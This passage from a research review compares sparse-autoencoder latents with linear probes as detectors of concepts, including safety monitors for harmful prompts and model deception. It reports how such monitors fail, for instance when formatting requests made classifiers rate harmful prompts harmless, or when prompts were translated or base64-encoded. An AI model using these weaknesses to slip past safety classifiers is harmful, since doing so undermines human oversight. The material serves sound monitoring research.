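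Part of the shortfall may come from the OR rule. It works when the pieces of a concept are alternatives, like the different arrangements that include a knight on f3. Klotz and colleagues illustrate feature splitting with a striped belly, which a dictionary might represent with one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Detecting a striped belly requires both to fire, but an OR rule would also flag plain bellies and striped wings. A k-latent probe could require both latents by giving each a weight too small to pass the threshold alone.

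In other cases, the concepts that the latents detect seem to have different boundaries from the annotators' labels. The group for orange upperparts fired most strongly on four birds with orange plumage, but three of them had the orange on their underside. A latent matched to "sports ball" fired most strongly on tennis scenes, one of which contained no visible ball.

Klotz and colleagues tested for such mismatches by using an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird with a solid breast and the same bird with a spotted one. They then checked whether the group for that attribute switched on or off with the change. For one type of SAE on the bird images, F1 scores improved with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Some of the latents that raise a group's F1 in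 larger dictionaries probably track things that accompany the attribute rather than the attribute itself.

The matching scores of Klotz and colleagues dropped clearly when they replaced the trained dictionary with an untrained one, so the scores do depend on training. This check matters because Shi and colleagues describe SAEs whose directions had barely moved from random initialisation, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

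### Parts of speech

Grammar allows a test on natural text with independent labels and thousands of examples. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3 8B on an English corpus in which every word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags. They encoded the activations at layer 30 with a sparse autoencoder that has 131,072 latents. For each tag, they trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all the latents and ranked those with positive weights. They then added latents from the top of the list until 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one of the selected latents.

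| Class | Latents needed for each tag |
|---|---|
| Open | adjectives 81, adverbs 72, proper nouns 60, verbs 52, interjections 38, nouns 34 |
| Closed | auxiliaries 28, pronouns 20, subordinating conjunctions 17, prepositions 16, numerals 12, determiners 11, particles 8, coordinating conjunctions 4 |
| Other | unclassifiable words 82, symbols 26, punctuation 7 |

Bondielli and colleagues print four of these counts, and the other thirteen follow from the percentages they give. The groups overlap, and together they contain 498 different latents, about 0.4% of the dictionary. The total is stable across the model, with 530 latents at layer 2 and 501 at layer 15, but individual groups change a lot in size. The preposition group, for example, shrinks from 71 latents at layer 2 to 16 at layer 30.

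A small group of latents could detect a grammatical category by responding to its individual words rather than to the category as a whole. English has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, so four latents that each respond to a particular word could cover nearly all of them. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the differences in group size mainly to how many word forms each category has.

The study included a probe on the raw activations, so readers can see where the gap arises. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 17 tags.

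| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| All latents | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The 498 gathered latents | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| As many random latents | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Raw word embedding, before the first layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Reducing the dictionary to 498 latents lowers macro F1 by 0.02. This is good evidence that a small group can stand in for the whole dictionary, and the result for random latents shows that it matters which latents are chosen. The larger drop, 0.06, comes between the raw activation and the full set of latents, before any are selected. It leaves the full set with the same score as the word embeddings, which the model looks up for each token without any context. On this task, then, the raw activation gives a classifier an advantage over knowing the word, but the dictionary does not.

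The 498 latents need a trained classifier to reach 0.76. The plain OR rule, which predicts a tag whenever any latent in its group fires, does far worse. When Bondielli and colleagues applied it to short constructed sentences such as "I see the dog", recall averaged 0.94 but precision only 0.19, for an F1 of 0.32. They trace some of the false detections to latents that fire on the first token of any sentence. The selection method also makes false detections likely, because it adds latents until the group covers the positives without limiting how often they fire elsewhere. On ordinary held-out text, the paper's figures imply that an average of 2.8 of the 17 groups fire on a noun and 4.3 on a pronoun. The groups contain information about grammar, but the classifier needs weights, including negative ones, to separate one tag from another.

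### Pooling latents over a whole prompt

In all of these experiments, the latents and the probe took the same single activation as input. Several teams have found that latents match or beat a probe on tasks that need one answer for a whole prompt.

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary experiments at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons. One classifier used raw activations from the middle layer of a language model as input, and the other used the latents of a dictionary for that layer. They trained both on synthetic prompts.

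The result depended on how the classifier combined tokens. When it pooled them by taking each latent's maximum over the prompt, it did as well as a classifier on the raw activations, or slightly better, on held-out synthetic prompts. Pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents as the last token does. But on a test set labelled "human", using only the last token worked better than pooling. With a dictionary of a million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, the classifier on the raw activations did slightly better on that set than the one on latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the pooled classifier may have overfitted to the synthetic prompts.

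The team found one such quirk by checking which latents had large weights. A latent for academic formatting instructions, such as word limits and italic headings, counted strongly towards "harmless" because harmless prompts in the synthetic data often contained such instructions. The team then took 300 harmful prompts and wrote three versions of each with formatting requests added. Both classifiers, including the one that did not use latents, rated almost all of these 900 prompts harmless. Inspecting the latents therefore helped the team find a fault in the training data, but training a classifier on latents did not prevent the fault from affecting it.

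The same work includes a two-level decision tree that uses three interpretable latents. One fires on mentions of dangerous pathogens, one on ways to aerosolise something, and one on ways to keep a pathogen viable. The thresholds are close to zero, so the tree does little more than check whether each latent fires. Deeper trees built on latents did worse than logistic regression but better than trees built on raw coordinates. This fits the reassembly view, but raw coordinates are a weak baseline, since a tree examines them one at a time and a concept's direction usually spans many of them.

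Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error, a − â. Adding its predictions to the latents closed the gap where the latents had done worse than the raw activations. But the error alone did about as well as the latents or the raw activations. This may be because the sparsity penalty makes latents fire too weakly, which leaves a small component along each active latent's direction in the error. If so, finding a concept in the error does not prove that the latents lack it.

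Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, got a clearer result in 2025. They tested a version of GPT-4o on detecting harassment, detecting violence, spotting wrong answers to factual questions, and judging the sentiment of film reviews. On the first three tasks, latents pooled across tokens beat a probe on the raw activations at the last token. For harassment, with the most training data, even ten latents were competitive. On sentiment, pooled latents fell behind when labels were few. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already carries most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise. Latents did better on this task when the classifier used only those from the last token.

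Jack Gallifant and co-authors also published favourable results in 2025 for SAE classifiers on Google's Gemma models. According to the October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, their baseline was the model's hidden state at the last token.

### A raw probe that reads every token

Comparing pooled latents with a last-token probe changes both the directions the classifier uses and how much of the prompt it can access. Pooled latents cover the whole prompt, but a last-token probe can detect a threat in the second sentence only if the model has carried that information forward to the last token.

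In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues separated the two by giving the raw probe access to every token as well. They did this with attention pooling, a learned weighting of the tokens. In its simplest form, with a_t the activation at token t, the probe computes

α_t = exp(q · a_t) / Σ_u exp(q · a_u)

s = Σ_t α_t (w · a_t) + b

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and w determines what the probe measures in those tokens. If one phrase in a long prompt reveals harmful intent, training can adjust q to give that phrase most of the weight. Pooled latents looked promising at first, but improved baselines gave similar results without any dictionary. Much of the apparent advantage of pooled latents therefore came from using more tokens.

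Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-pooled probe, so their results do not refute this objection. Their raw-activation baselines used the last token, the maximum of each coordinate, or the mean over tokens. Two of their other findings support the objection. When they added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, a probe on the last token's raw activations matched the pooled latents when labels were plentiful and generally did better when they were few. The question probably makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, where the probe can use it.

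They also pooled the encoder's values before the step that sets most of them to zero, and the classifier did equally well, so sparse firing made no measurable difference in these tests. The dictionary still helped, because max-pooling is useful along its encoder directions but not on the raw coordinates. It found those directions without labels, whereas an attention-pooled probe has to learn its directions from the labelled examples.

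In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that pooling latents does not settle the dispute between Gallifant's team and Kantamneni's. Both teams tested pooled latents, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. A researcher could attribute the difference to the choice of baseline only by holding the model, the data, the selection of latents and the classifier fixed. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude more narrowly from the Kantamneni team's experiments that, within one study, adding a stronger raw baseline reduces the advantage of pooled latents.

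The favourable studies also had different results on prompts in a new language. Bricken and colleagues tested their classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The latents had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw activations. Tillman and Mossing trained on English passages and tested on other languages, where the pooled latents did worse than a last-token raw probe that had matched them on English. The methods' scores were closer when they trained on one format, either conversations or isolated passages, and tested on the other. Latents also generalised worse than a raw probe in the main benchmark of Kantamneni and colleagues and in the harmful-intent study by Smith and colleagues.

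Differences in the dictionaries' training data may explain some of this disagreement. Bricken and colleagues got the 0.96 with a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology, and found that extra biology text improved the latents on every test set except the "human" one. Tillman and Mossing trained their dictionaries without any data related to their tasks.

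## The case that a group of latents falls short of the probe

Most of the studies in which latents match or beat a probe cover only a few tasks, and in several the strongest probe reads only the last token. Critics argue that these results weaken when researchers test many tasks and put as much work into the raw-activation baselines as into the latents. They accept that adding latents helps, and that a group of latents can come close to a raw probe on prompts like the training prompts. But they argue that the gap widens on prompts that a safety monitor's developer did not anticipate, because the group loses more accuracy than the probe. The monitor has to work on those prompts too, and in the critics' view a missed case matters most there.

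The main evidence comes from two studies published in early 2025, one by Kantamneni's team and one by Smith's. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, so the studies are not fully independent. Both teams had expected latents to have an advantage, at least in difficult conditions.

### 113 tasks and five baselines

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks with prompts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. The tasks range from easy ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, to hard ones, such as judging whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. In the main experiments, every method used the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and up to 1,024 training examples.

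Five methods used the raw activation: logistic regression (the linear probe), logistic regression on the activation's main axes of variation, a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the labels of the most similar training examples, boosted decision trees, and a small neural network. For the latents, the team used only logistic regression, on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest mean difference between the classes. They chose 16 to make the probes easy to interpret and 128 for accuracy. The latents came from dictionaries of three widths, ranging from about 16,000 to a million latents.

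They then imitated a practitioner who has to choose a method before seeing the test data. Let B be the five baselines and S the probes on latents. For any collection of methods M, let T(M) be the test AUC of whichever method in M has the highest validation AUC. The benefit of having latents available is

Δ = T(B ∪ S) − T(B)

Δ is zero when a baseline has the highest validation AUC. A probe on latents had the highest validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, so Δ was zero on the other 99. The average Δ over all 113 tasks was slightly negative, which means the average loss on those 14 tasks was about eight times as large.

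An extra option can lower the score because the validation data are limited. With 1,024 examples, about 205 go to validation, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 for a method with a true AUC of 0.9. A slightly worse method can therefore come first by luck. Offering several probes on latents makes this more likely, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that it may count against latents. However, when they compared the best probe on latents directly with the baseline, the latents still did worse on average.

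The limit of 128 latents is a more serious handicap, since test scores were still rising at 512. A larger group would probably have closed a little more of the gap, though it would have been harder to inspect. Pooling latents over all tokens also helped, raising their share of wins from 2.2% to 19.6% of tasks, but the share fell to 8.7% once the comparison included a raw probe with attention pooling.

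The team repeated much of the benchmark on a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Latents beat the baselines on a few tasks but again brought no average benefit. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model recognises that a question is answerable, and also reported that raw probes outperform SAE latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a gap between probes and SAEs on artificial data, where every label is correct, so ambiguous labels cannot explain it. Linear probes for the 4,096 most common features had a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Their benchmark treats each latent as a separate classifier, so a group might score higher than 0.88.

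*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports F1 scores for combinations of latents on Imagenette, a small collection of photographs. The best combinations reached 0.897 with a TopK dictionary and 0.752 with a ReLU dictionary, compared with about 0.998 for a linear classifier on the original representation. The size of this gap is not reliable, because the classifier was scored on its own training data and the methods did not have the same supervision.

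### Few, unbalanced and wrong labels

A probe trained on raw activations already works well when it has plenty of clean labels. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to be more useful when the labels are poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. They tested three such conditions.

| Condition | What the team varied | Values tested |
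|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Number of training examples | 20 values from 2 to 1,024 |
| Class imbalance | Share of positives, in training and test data | 19 values from 5% to 95% |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped at random | 11 values from 0% to 50% |

Latents did not meaningfully improve results on average at any of these values, although the selection procedure chose them on as many as 40 tasks at a time. With very few examples, it chose them mainly because most methods had a perfect validation score and the team broke ties in favour of latents. With unbalanced classes, it chose latents more often as the imbalance grew, but the average test score still did not improve.

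Because wrong validation labels cannot be used to choose the best method, the team tested label noise by comparing raw logistic regression directly with a probe on 128 latents. The latents scored higher on some tasks but performed poorly as the noise increased. Smith and colleagues summarise the benchmark as showing that latents have an advantage when many labels are wrong and possibly when data are scarce, but the averages in the benchmark paper do not support that summary.

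One example does support the original hope. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fires on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. For instance, "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labeled grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels.

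The team trained three classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a 128-latent probe and then the raw probe, so the single latent reproduced the fewest labelling errors. But the three classifiers were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have done somewhat worse than the other two on those with correct labels. The raw probe's disagreements with the labels also revealed the same kind of errors.

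Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports a result that favours latents. It built detectors of personal information for the online retailer Rakuten, which deployed them, and says that probes on SAE latents outperformed other methods under label noise and on languages other than English. This is a company's account of its own product on one task, so it is weaker evidence than an average over 113 tasks. The two results are compatible, because the average does not rule out an advantage on particular tasks.

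### Prompts from a new source

Kantamneni and colleagues prepared shifted versions of eight tasks for the out-of-distribution tests. They took two from an existing collection of harder examples, one for grammar and one for logical entailment. For three others, they changed the language of the text. The last three tasks are to identify whether a historical figure is male, American or a politician, and for these they altered how the names appeared or used cartoon characters instead.

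They trained on the original tasks and tested on 300 shifted examples from each. They again compared raw logistic regression with a single probe on latents, this time from a dictionary with a width of 131,000 and an L0 of 114. Raw logistic regression generalised better overall. The OR rule's equal weighting of latents cannot explain the difference, because both methods used trained weights.

The team considered two explanations for the poor generalisation. The probe might use latents that match coincidental patterns in the training data, or it might use relevant latents that stop working on the new data. If irrelevant latents cause the failure, removing them should help. The team tested this on three tasks where latents had generalised badly: the phrase "living room", entailment, and politicians.

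For each task, the team took the eight latents with the largest mean difference and had one language model describe them. A second language model ranked the descriptions by relevance, placing lower any that seemed unlikely to still apply after the shift. They then trained probes on the top latent alone, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

Cutting the group from eight latents to one raised the out-of-distribution AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. For politicians, the preprint's main text says that AUC "increases by 0.077 after pruning", but "increases" is almost certainly a mistake for "decreases". The main text concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUC fell, and the appendix says that pruning failed on this task.

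Removing latents therefore helped on two tasks and hurt the third, and the gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. The "living room" results, for which the team trained on English sentences and tested on French ones, show why. The eight latents below are in order of relevance, each with its own AUC.

| What the latent's description mentions | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
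| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations and settings, especially indoors | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places and attractions, often in travel | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Computing and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The first latent is nearly perfect in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any of the translations, and it did not fire on the French one. None of the other seven latents makes up for this. The best of the eight in French is the latent for laboratory equipment, which the language model had ranked last. The team did not investigate why, but suggests that the latent's description may be wrong or that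 it may detect some quirk of the French test sentences.

Selecting more latents from the same training data would not necessarily fix this. If the dictionary has a latent that fires only on the French phrase, it is zero on every English sentence, so its mean difference is zero and the selection rule ranks it last. Labels can only help a researcher find latents for the parts of a concept that appear in the labelled examples. A raw probe trained on the same labels can still work in French if the model represents the phrase along a similar direction in both languages.

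### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues looked more closely at one task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. Their training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts to make them look less harmful. They also created harmless prompts that look harmful by placing harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words. A detector that responds only to dangerous words would therefore make mistakes on both harmful and harmless prompts.

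For the 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, the team changed the sources, the jailbreaks and the innocent requests. They also included harmless prompts that language models often refuse because the prompts sound toxic.

The raw probe's AUC was 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single latent failed to fit even the training data. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data improved single latents considerably. Some came close to the raw probe, but none matched it.

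The team then trained probes on 2 to 50 latents. Selecting the latents by mean difference or by an L1 penalty gave similar results. The probe needed about 20 latents to fit the training set, but five or more were enough to close most of the gap to the raw probe, although a small gap usually remained.

A group of latents was nearly perfect on familiar data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts, while the raw probe performed almost as well as before. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Their possible explanations include that the dictionary is flawed and that harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts.

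A small drop in AUC can be serious for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed in each class with the same spread, and the operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The recall then depends on the AUC as follows.

| AUC | Harmful prompts detected at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 50% |

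Real scores may not be normally distributed, but the example shows that two detectors with excellent AUCs can miss very different numbers of harmful prompts.

Two features of the study favour the raw probe. The probe scored almost perfectly, so the latents could at best tie with it. The team also used latents to clean the data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated the classes seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed several such formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the raw probe would presumably have learned them too and generalised less well. Smith and colleagues think a developer without a sparse autoencoder could have found these differences another way, but more slowly.

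They also warn that their results may not extend to every kind of new data. The study covers one concept in one model, and many of their changes to the dictionary's training made no measurable difference, which may mean the test was too noisy to detect small effects. The benchmark's eight shifted tasks broaden the evidence for the conclusion, and the harmful-intent study adds a realistic safety task with a much larger test set.

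### Deception and rare misbehaviour

Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, compared the two methods in its 2025 work on detecting deception, which safety monitors are most needed to catch. According to Smith and colleagues, linear probes again outperformed probes on SAE latents. They do not give the size of the difference, so this result is stronger evidence for which method is better than for how much the difference matters.

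Examples of real deception may be much rarer than the positives in any of these training sets. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether a detector can learn from one to ten positives when negatives are plentiful. Their most extreme case had one positive and 1,750 negatives, so less than 0.1% of the examples were positive. In the imbalance test from the benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues, at least 5% of the training examples were positive.

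Several kinds of probe were trained to detect spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes on latents used 1,024 latents selected by mean difference, many more than anyone would inspect by hand. For the spam task, that is one in sixteen of the dictionary's latents.

With one to ten positives, using all the negatives instead of an equal number of each class raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit nearly disappeared. It also carried over poorly to a new source. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam detectors on text messages, using all the negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false alarm rate by 0.031. These averages combine different kinds of probe, so they suggest that scarce positives are manageable but don't show whether latents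 or raw activations work better.

Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam in the style of the few real examples. Probes on latents kept improving when the extra messages brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, while the gains for linear probes tapered off. Latents may be less sensitive to the repetitive style of generated text, but this result comes from one task, and spam is a simple concept for a modern language model.

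### One layer for every task

A reader of the benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues objected that using layer 20 for every task is unfair to latents. A model might represent a concept with a few clear features at another layer, but with many weakly related ones at layer 20. A probe on the raw activations can add up these weak signals, and some of the baselines can also combine them nonlinearly, but a probe limited to 16 latents cannot use most of them. The reader proposed a fairer test that would let the selection procedure choose each method at any of several layers.

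A reply in the same discussion accepted that a fixed layer somewhat favours raw probes, but predicted that changing the layer would make little difference. The Llama results do not settle whether that is true, because the team also chose that model's layer by the baselines' performance. Tillman and Mossing tuned the layer and got better results, but they also pooled latents over the whole prompt, so the improvement may have come from the pooling.

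The objection could explain failures on a task such as entailment, where perhaps no small group of latents at layer 20 represents the concept. It explains the "living room" failure less well, because layer 20 has a latent that detects the phrase almost perfectly in English but does not respond to it in French. Another layer might have a latent that fires in both languages, but a researcher with only English examples would have no basis for choosing it over one that fires only in English.

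### When the raw probe fails on new data

Although the raw probe gets strong results on new prompts, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can also fail out of distribution when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The earlier example of three features in a plane, with directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120° to one another, shows how this can happen.

Suppose the training data contain features 1 and 2 together, or features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. A probe for feature 1 can separate these cases perfectly with a weight vector w at right angles to d₂, for which

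w · d₁ = √3/2, w · d₂ = 0, w · d₃ = −√3/2

Its score is positive whenever feature 1 is present in the training data and negative whenever feature 3 is. Now let features 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, with strengths x₁ and x₃. The score is

w · a = (√3/2)(x₁ − x₃)

With a threshold of zero, the probe misses feature 1 whenever feature 3 is stronger, even though it made no errors in training. In a similar three-feature example in the paper, SAEs also fail to reconstruct the new combination, even with full supervision. Sparse coding recovers all three features by searching for a sparse combination of directions separately for each activation.

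## The case that the probe is the wrong standard

Some researchers doubt that a group of latents should have to match the linear probe's score, as both views so far assume. Training a probe finds the direction that best predicts the labels, and that direction may combine many cues, none of which is the concept itself. If a dictionary gave each cue its own latent, it would be working as intended, but a small group of its latents would still score below the probe. That gap would not be evidence that the dictionary had missed a concept the network uses.

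Suppose a model has no feature for harmful intent, but has features for weapons, secrecy, role-play, contempt for rules and fifty other things that are each slightly more common in harmful prompts. Training a probe can give each of these features a small weight, so that the weighted sum separates harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Smith and colleagues give this as one possible interpretation of their own result, in which the sparse autoencoder works as intended and the probe captures a mixture of many concepts.

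Changing one training setting can also greatly change a probe's direction, and the concepts it relies on, while barely affecting its accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on a true-or-false task with penalties of different strengths. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. They then compared the 30 latents that mattered most to each probe with the 30 that mattered most to a probe trained without a penalty. Their overlap figures imply that 23 of the 30 were the same under a mild penalty, but only 4 under the strongest.

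A high score for latents is also weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries with core components frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones when researchers used the best single latent for each concept.

Probes and dictionaries also have different purposes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) treats a probe as a measure of how well all 256 coordinates together predict a property, and latents as parts that a researcher can identify and test one by one. A probe predicted one kind of reconstruction error with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the study's checks for that error. A group of latents might have done better than any single one.

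### Four explanations of the harmful-intent result

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a simple logical combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and signs of a jailbreak, and expected each concept to have one latent or a small cluster. To work out why the groups of latents did worse than the raw probe, they sorted the patterns a probe can learn into noise, which is found only in the training examples; spurious correlations, which also hold for other prompts from the same sources but not elsewhere; and true signal, which holds everywhere. Both methods were nearly perfect on unseen prompts from the training sources, so noise did not explain the gap. The groups of latents must have relied more on spurious correlations than the raw probe did, or captured less of the true signal.

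The team offers four explanations, which appear in the first column below. The predictions in the other columns follow from how each read-out works.

| Explanation | OR rule | Full-code probe | Prompts from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few basic concepts | Scores poorly even with perfect latents | Comes close to the raw probe, given enough labels | Small groups lose accuracy, while the full-code probe holds up |
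| The dictionary learned the basic concepts badly | Misses cases or raises false alarms where a latent is faulty | Recovers part of the loss by using other latents as corrections | Groups fail where the new prompts fall into a latent's blind spots |
| The dictionary lacks some of the directions that the concept needs | Misses the cases that depend on those directions | Stays below the raw probe, however many latents it uses | The full-code probe also falls behind |
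| Spurious cues have latents as good as those for the true signal | Scores well on familiar prompts | Scores well on familiar prompts | Both drop, until someone removes the cues |

A mixture of explanations fits the published results better than any single one. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap to the raw probe. Because fine-tuning changes the dictionary but not the model's own concepts, this is evidence that the dictionary had learned some concepts badly or missed them. Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did worse than raw probes on the new prompts, as expected if the dictionary lacks some directions.

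A shortage of relevant training text does not seem to explain the missing directions. The team tried adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data and resetting some latents so they could learn new concepts. Neither made a significant difference, though the measurements were noisy.

Spurious cues probably explain only part of the gap. Smith and colleagues had already removed the cues they could find, and in the benchmark by Kantamneni and colleagues, pruning irrelevant latents recovered much less than the performance lost under the distribution shift. A probe on all the latents would help show whether the concept is complex or the dictionary is incomplete, but Smith and colleagues report only probes on up to 50 latents and on the reconstruction.

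Smith and colleagues also guess that there are several causes. Better training could fix badly learned or missing concepts. If harmful intent is not a simple function of the model's concepts, the problem may lie in the method itself, since people want a dictionary to isolate concepts like this one. Or harmful intent may be a vague concept that depends on the values of whoever writes the labelling rules, though Smith and colleagues point out that the linear probe's good generalisation would then be surprising.

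### Spurious cues and wrong labels

If the labels contain errors or accidental patterns, a detector can score well for the wrong reason or be marked down for correct answers. Researchers have found both label errors and accidental patterns by reading the text on which individual latents fire.

In the harmful-intent study, the question-mark latent revealed that a detector could have used a question mark as a spurious sign that a prompt was harmless. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed this from linear probes alone, without reading the data. They add that the dictionary need not belong to the model under study, because the fault is in the data. A developer could inspect the prompts with a small open model that has dictionaries, then train a probe on a larger model.

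*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar case, in a task to tell human-written texts from ones written by ChatGPT. One latent scored an AUC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team checked the last token of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In another task, to identify headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent had an AUC of 0.78 and a description that mentioned strings of numbers.

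Testing the grammar latent exposed wrong labels in CoLA. The latent's AUC against the original labels was only 0.76, which would normally suggest a mediocre detector. But when the latent and the labels were each compared with the language models' majority vote, they were about equally accurate. The vote implied that a quarter of the labels are wrong, in which case a perfect detector of grammar would agree with only 75% of them. The true error rate may be lower, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with 13% of the labels.

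But simpler methods found the same faults. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their raw logistic regression probe for machine-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. The raw probe for grammar also picked out mislabeled sentences. The team found both faults through latents before checking whether a probe could reveal them, so the comparison doesn't show that a researcher with only a probe would have thought to look.

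Kantamneni and colleagues see two remaining advantages for latents. Many latents in public collections already have descriptions, and a group of latents can reveal several separate cues, which a probe may blend into a single direction.

In the harmful-intent study, cleaning the data also helped the raw probe, so the probe's final score is partly due to the dictionary. This is a reason to credit latents as a tool for inspecting data, but it doesn't explain why they did worse than the probe once both had the same clean data.

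### Concepts that occupy several dimensions

A linear probe may also be a poor standard when no single direction represents the concept. For example, the activations for the seven days of the week might be evenly spaced around a circle, with the activations for all other words at its centre. A linear probe divides this plane with a straight line. Any line that keeps the centre on the negative side has at most four days on the positive side, so the probe misses at least three.

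An SAE could have seven latents, each with an encoder row that points at one day and a threshold of 0.7. A latent's dot product is 1 with its own day, 0.62 with the two neighbouring days and 0 with the centre. Each latent fires only on its own day, so an OR rule over all seven detects every day with no false alarms. The raw probe can match this only if the days also share a component at right angles to the plane.

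*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) tests ways of locating concepts with many instances in four language models. The concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The benchmark scores steering, which means changing a model's activations to influence what it writes, and does not score detection.

To select latents, the team compared each one with labelled examples at nine thresholds, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

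MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. The team kept the best value for each latent and selected up to 16 latents with the highest values.

An OR rule treats latents as alternatives, but the benchmark's main method combines them into a space. The decoder columns of the selected latents become the columns of a matrix M. The team draws random coefficients z, computes a point s, and moves the activation a towards it:

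s = Mz + m

a′ = (1 − α)a + αs

Here α sets the strength of the change and m is an offset, which is zero for the latents. The model then continues writing from a′. If M and m capture "animals", the output should mention animals, and different points should produce different animals. Drawing each point along one randomly chosen latent is closer to an OR rule, but this did slightly worse.

A language model judged the outputs. The overall score is the harmonic mean of four scores from 0 to 2: presence of the concept, fluency, adherence to the original instruction, and diversity of the instances.

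| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| One supervised direction, from a difference in means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Several directions from a linear probe, with an offset | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Several directions from differences between class means, with an offset | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
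| Random directions around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The selected latents beat the single supervised direction on three of the four models, but the margin was smaller than the variation in scores between concepts and data splits. On every model, the latents scored below supervised methods that used several directions. One direction seems too few for a concept such as animals, but the supervised methods were better than the latents at finding the others.

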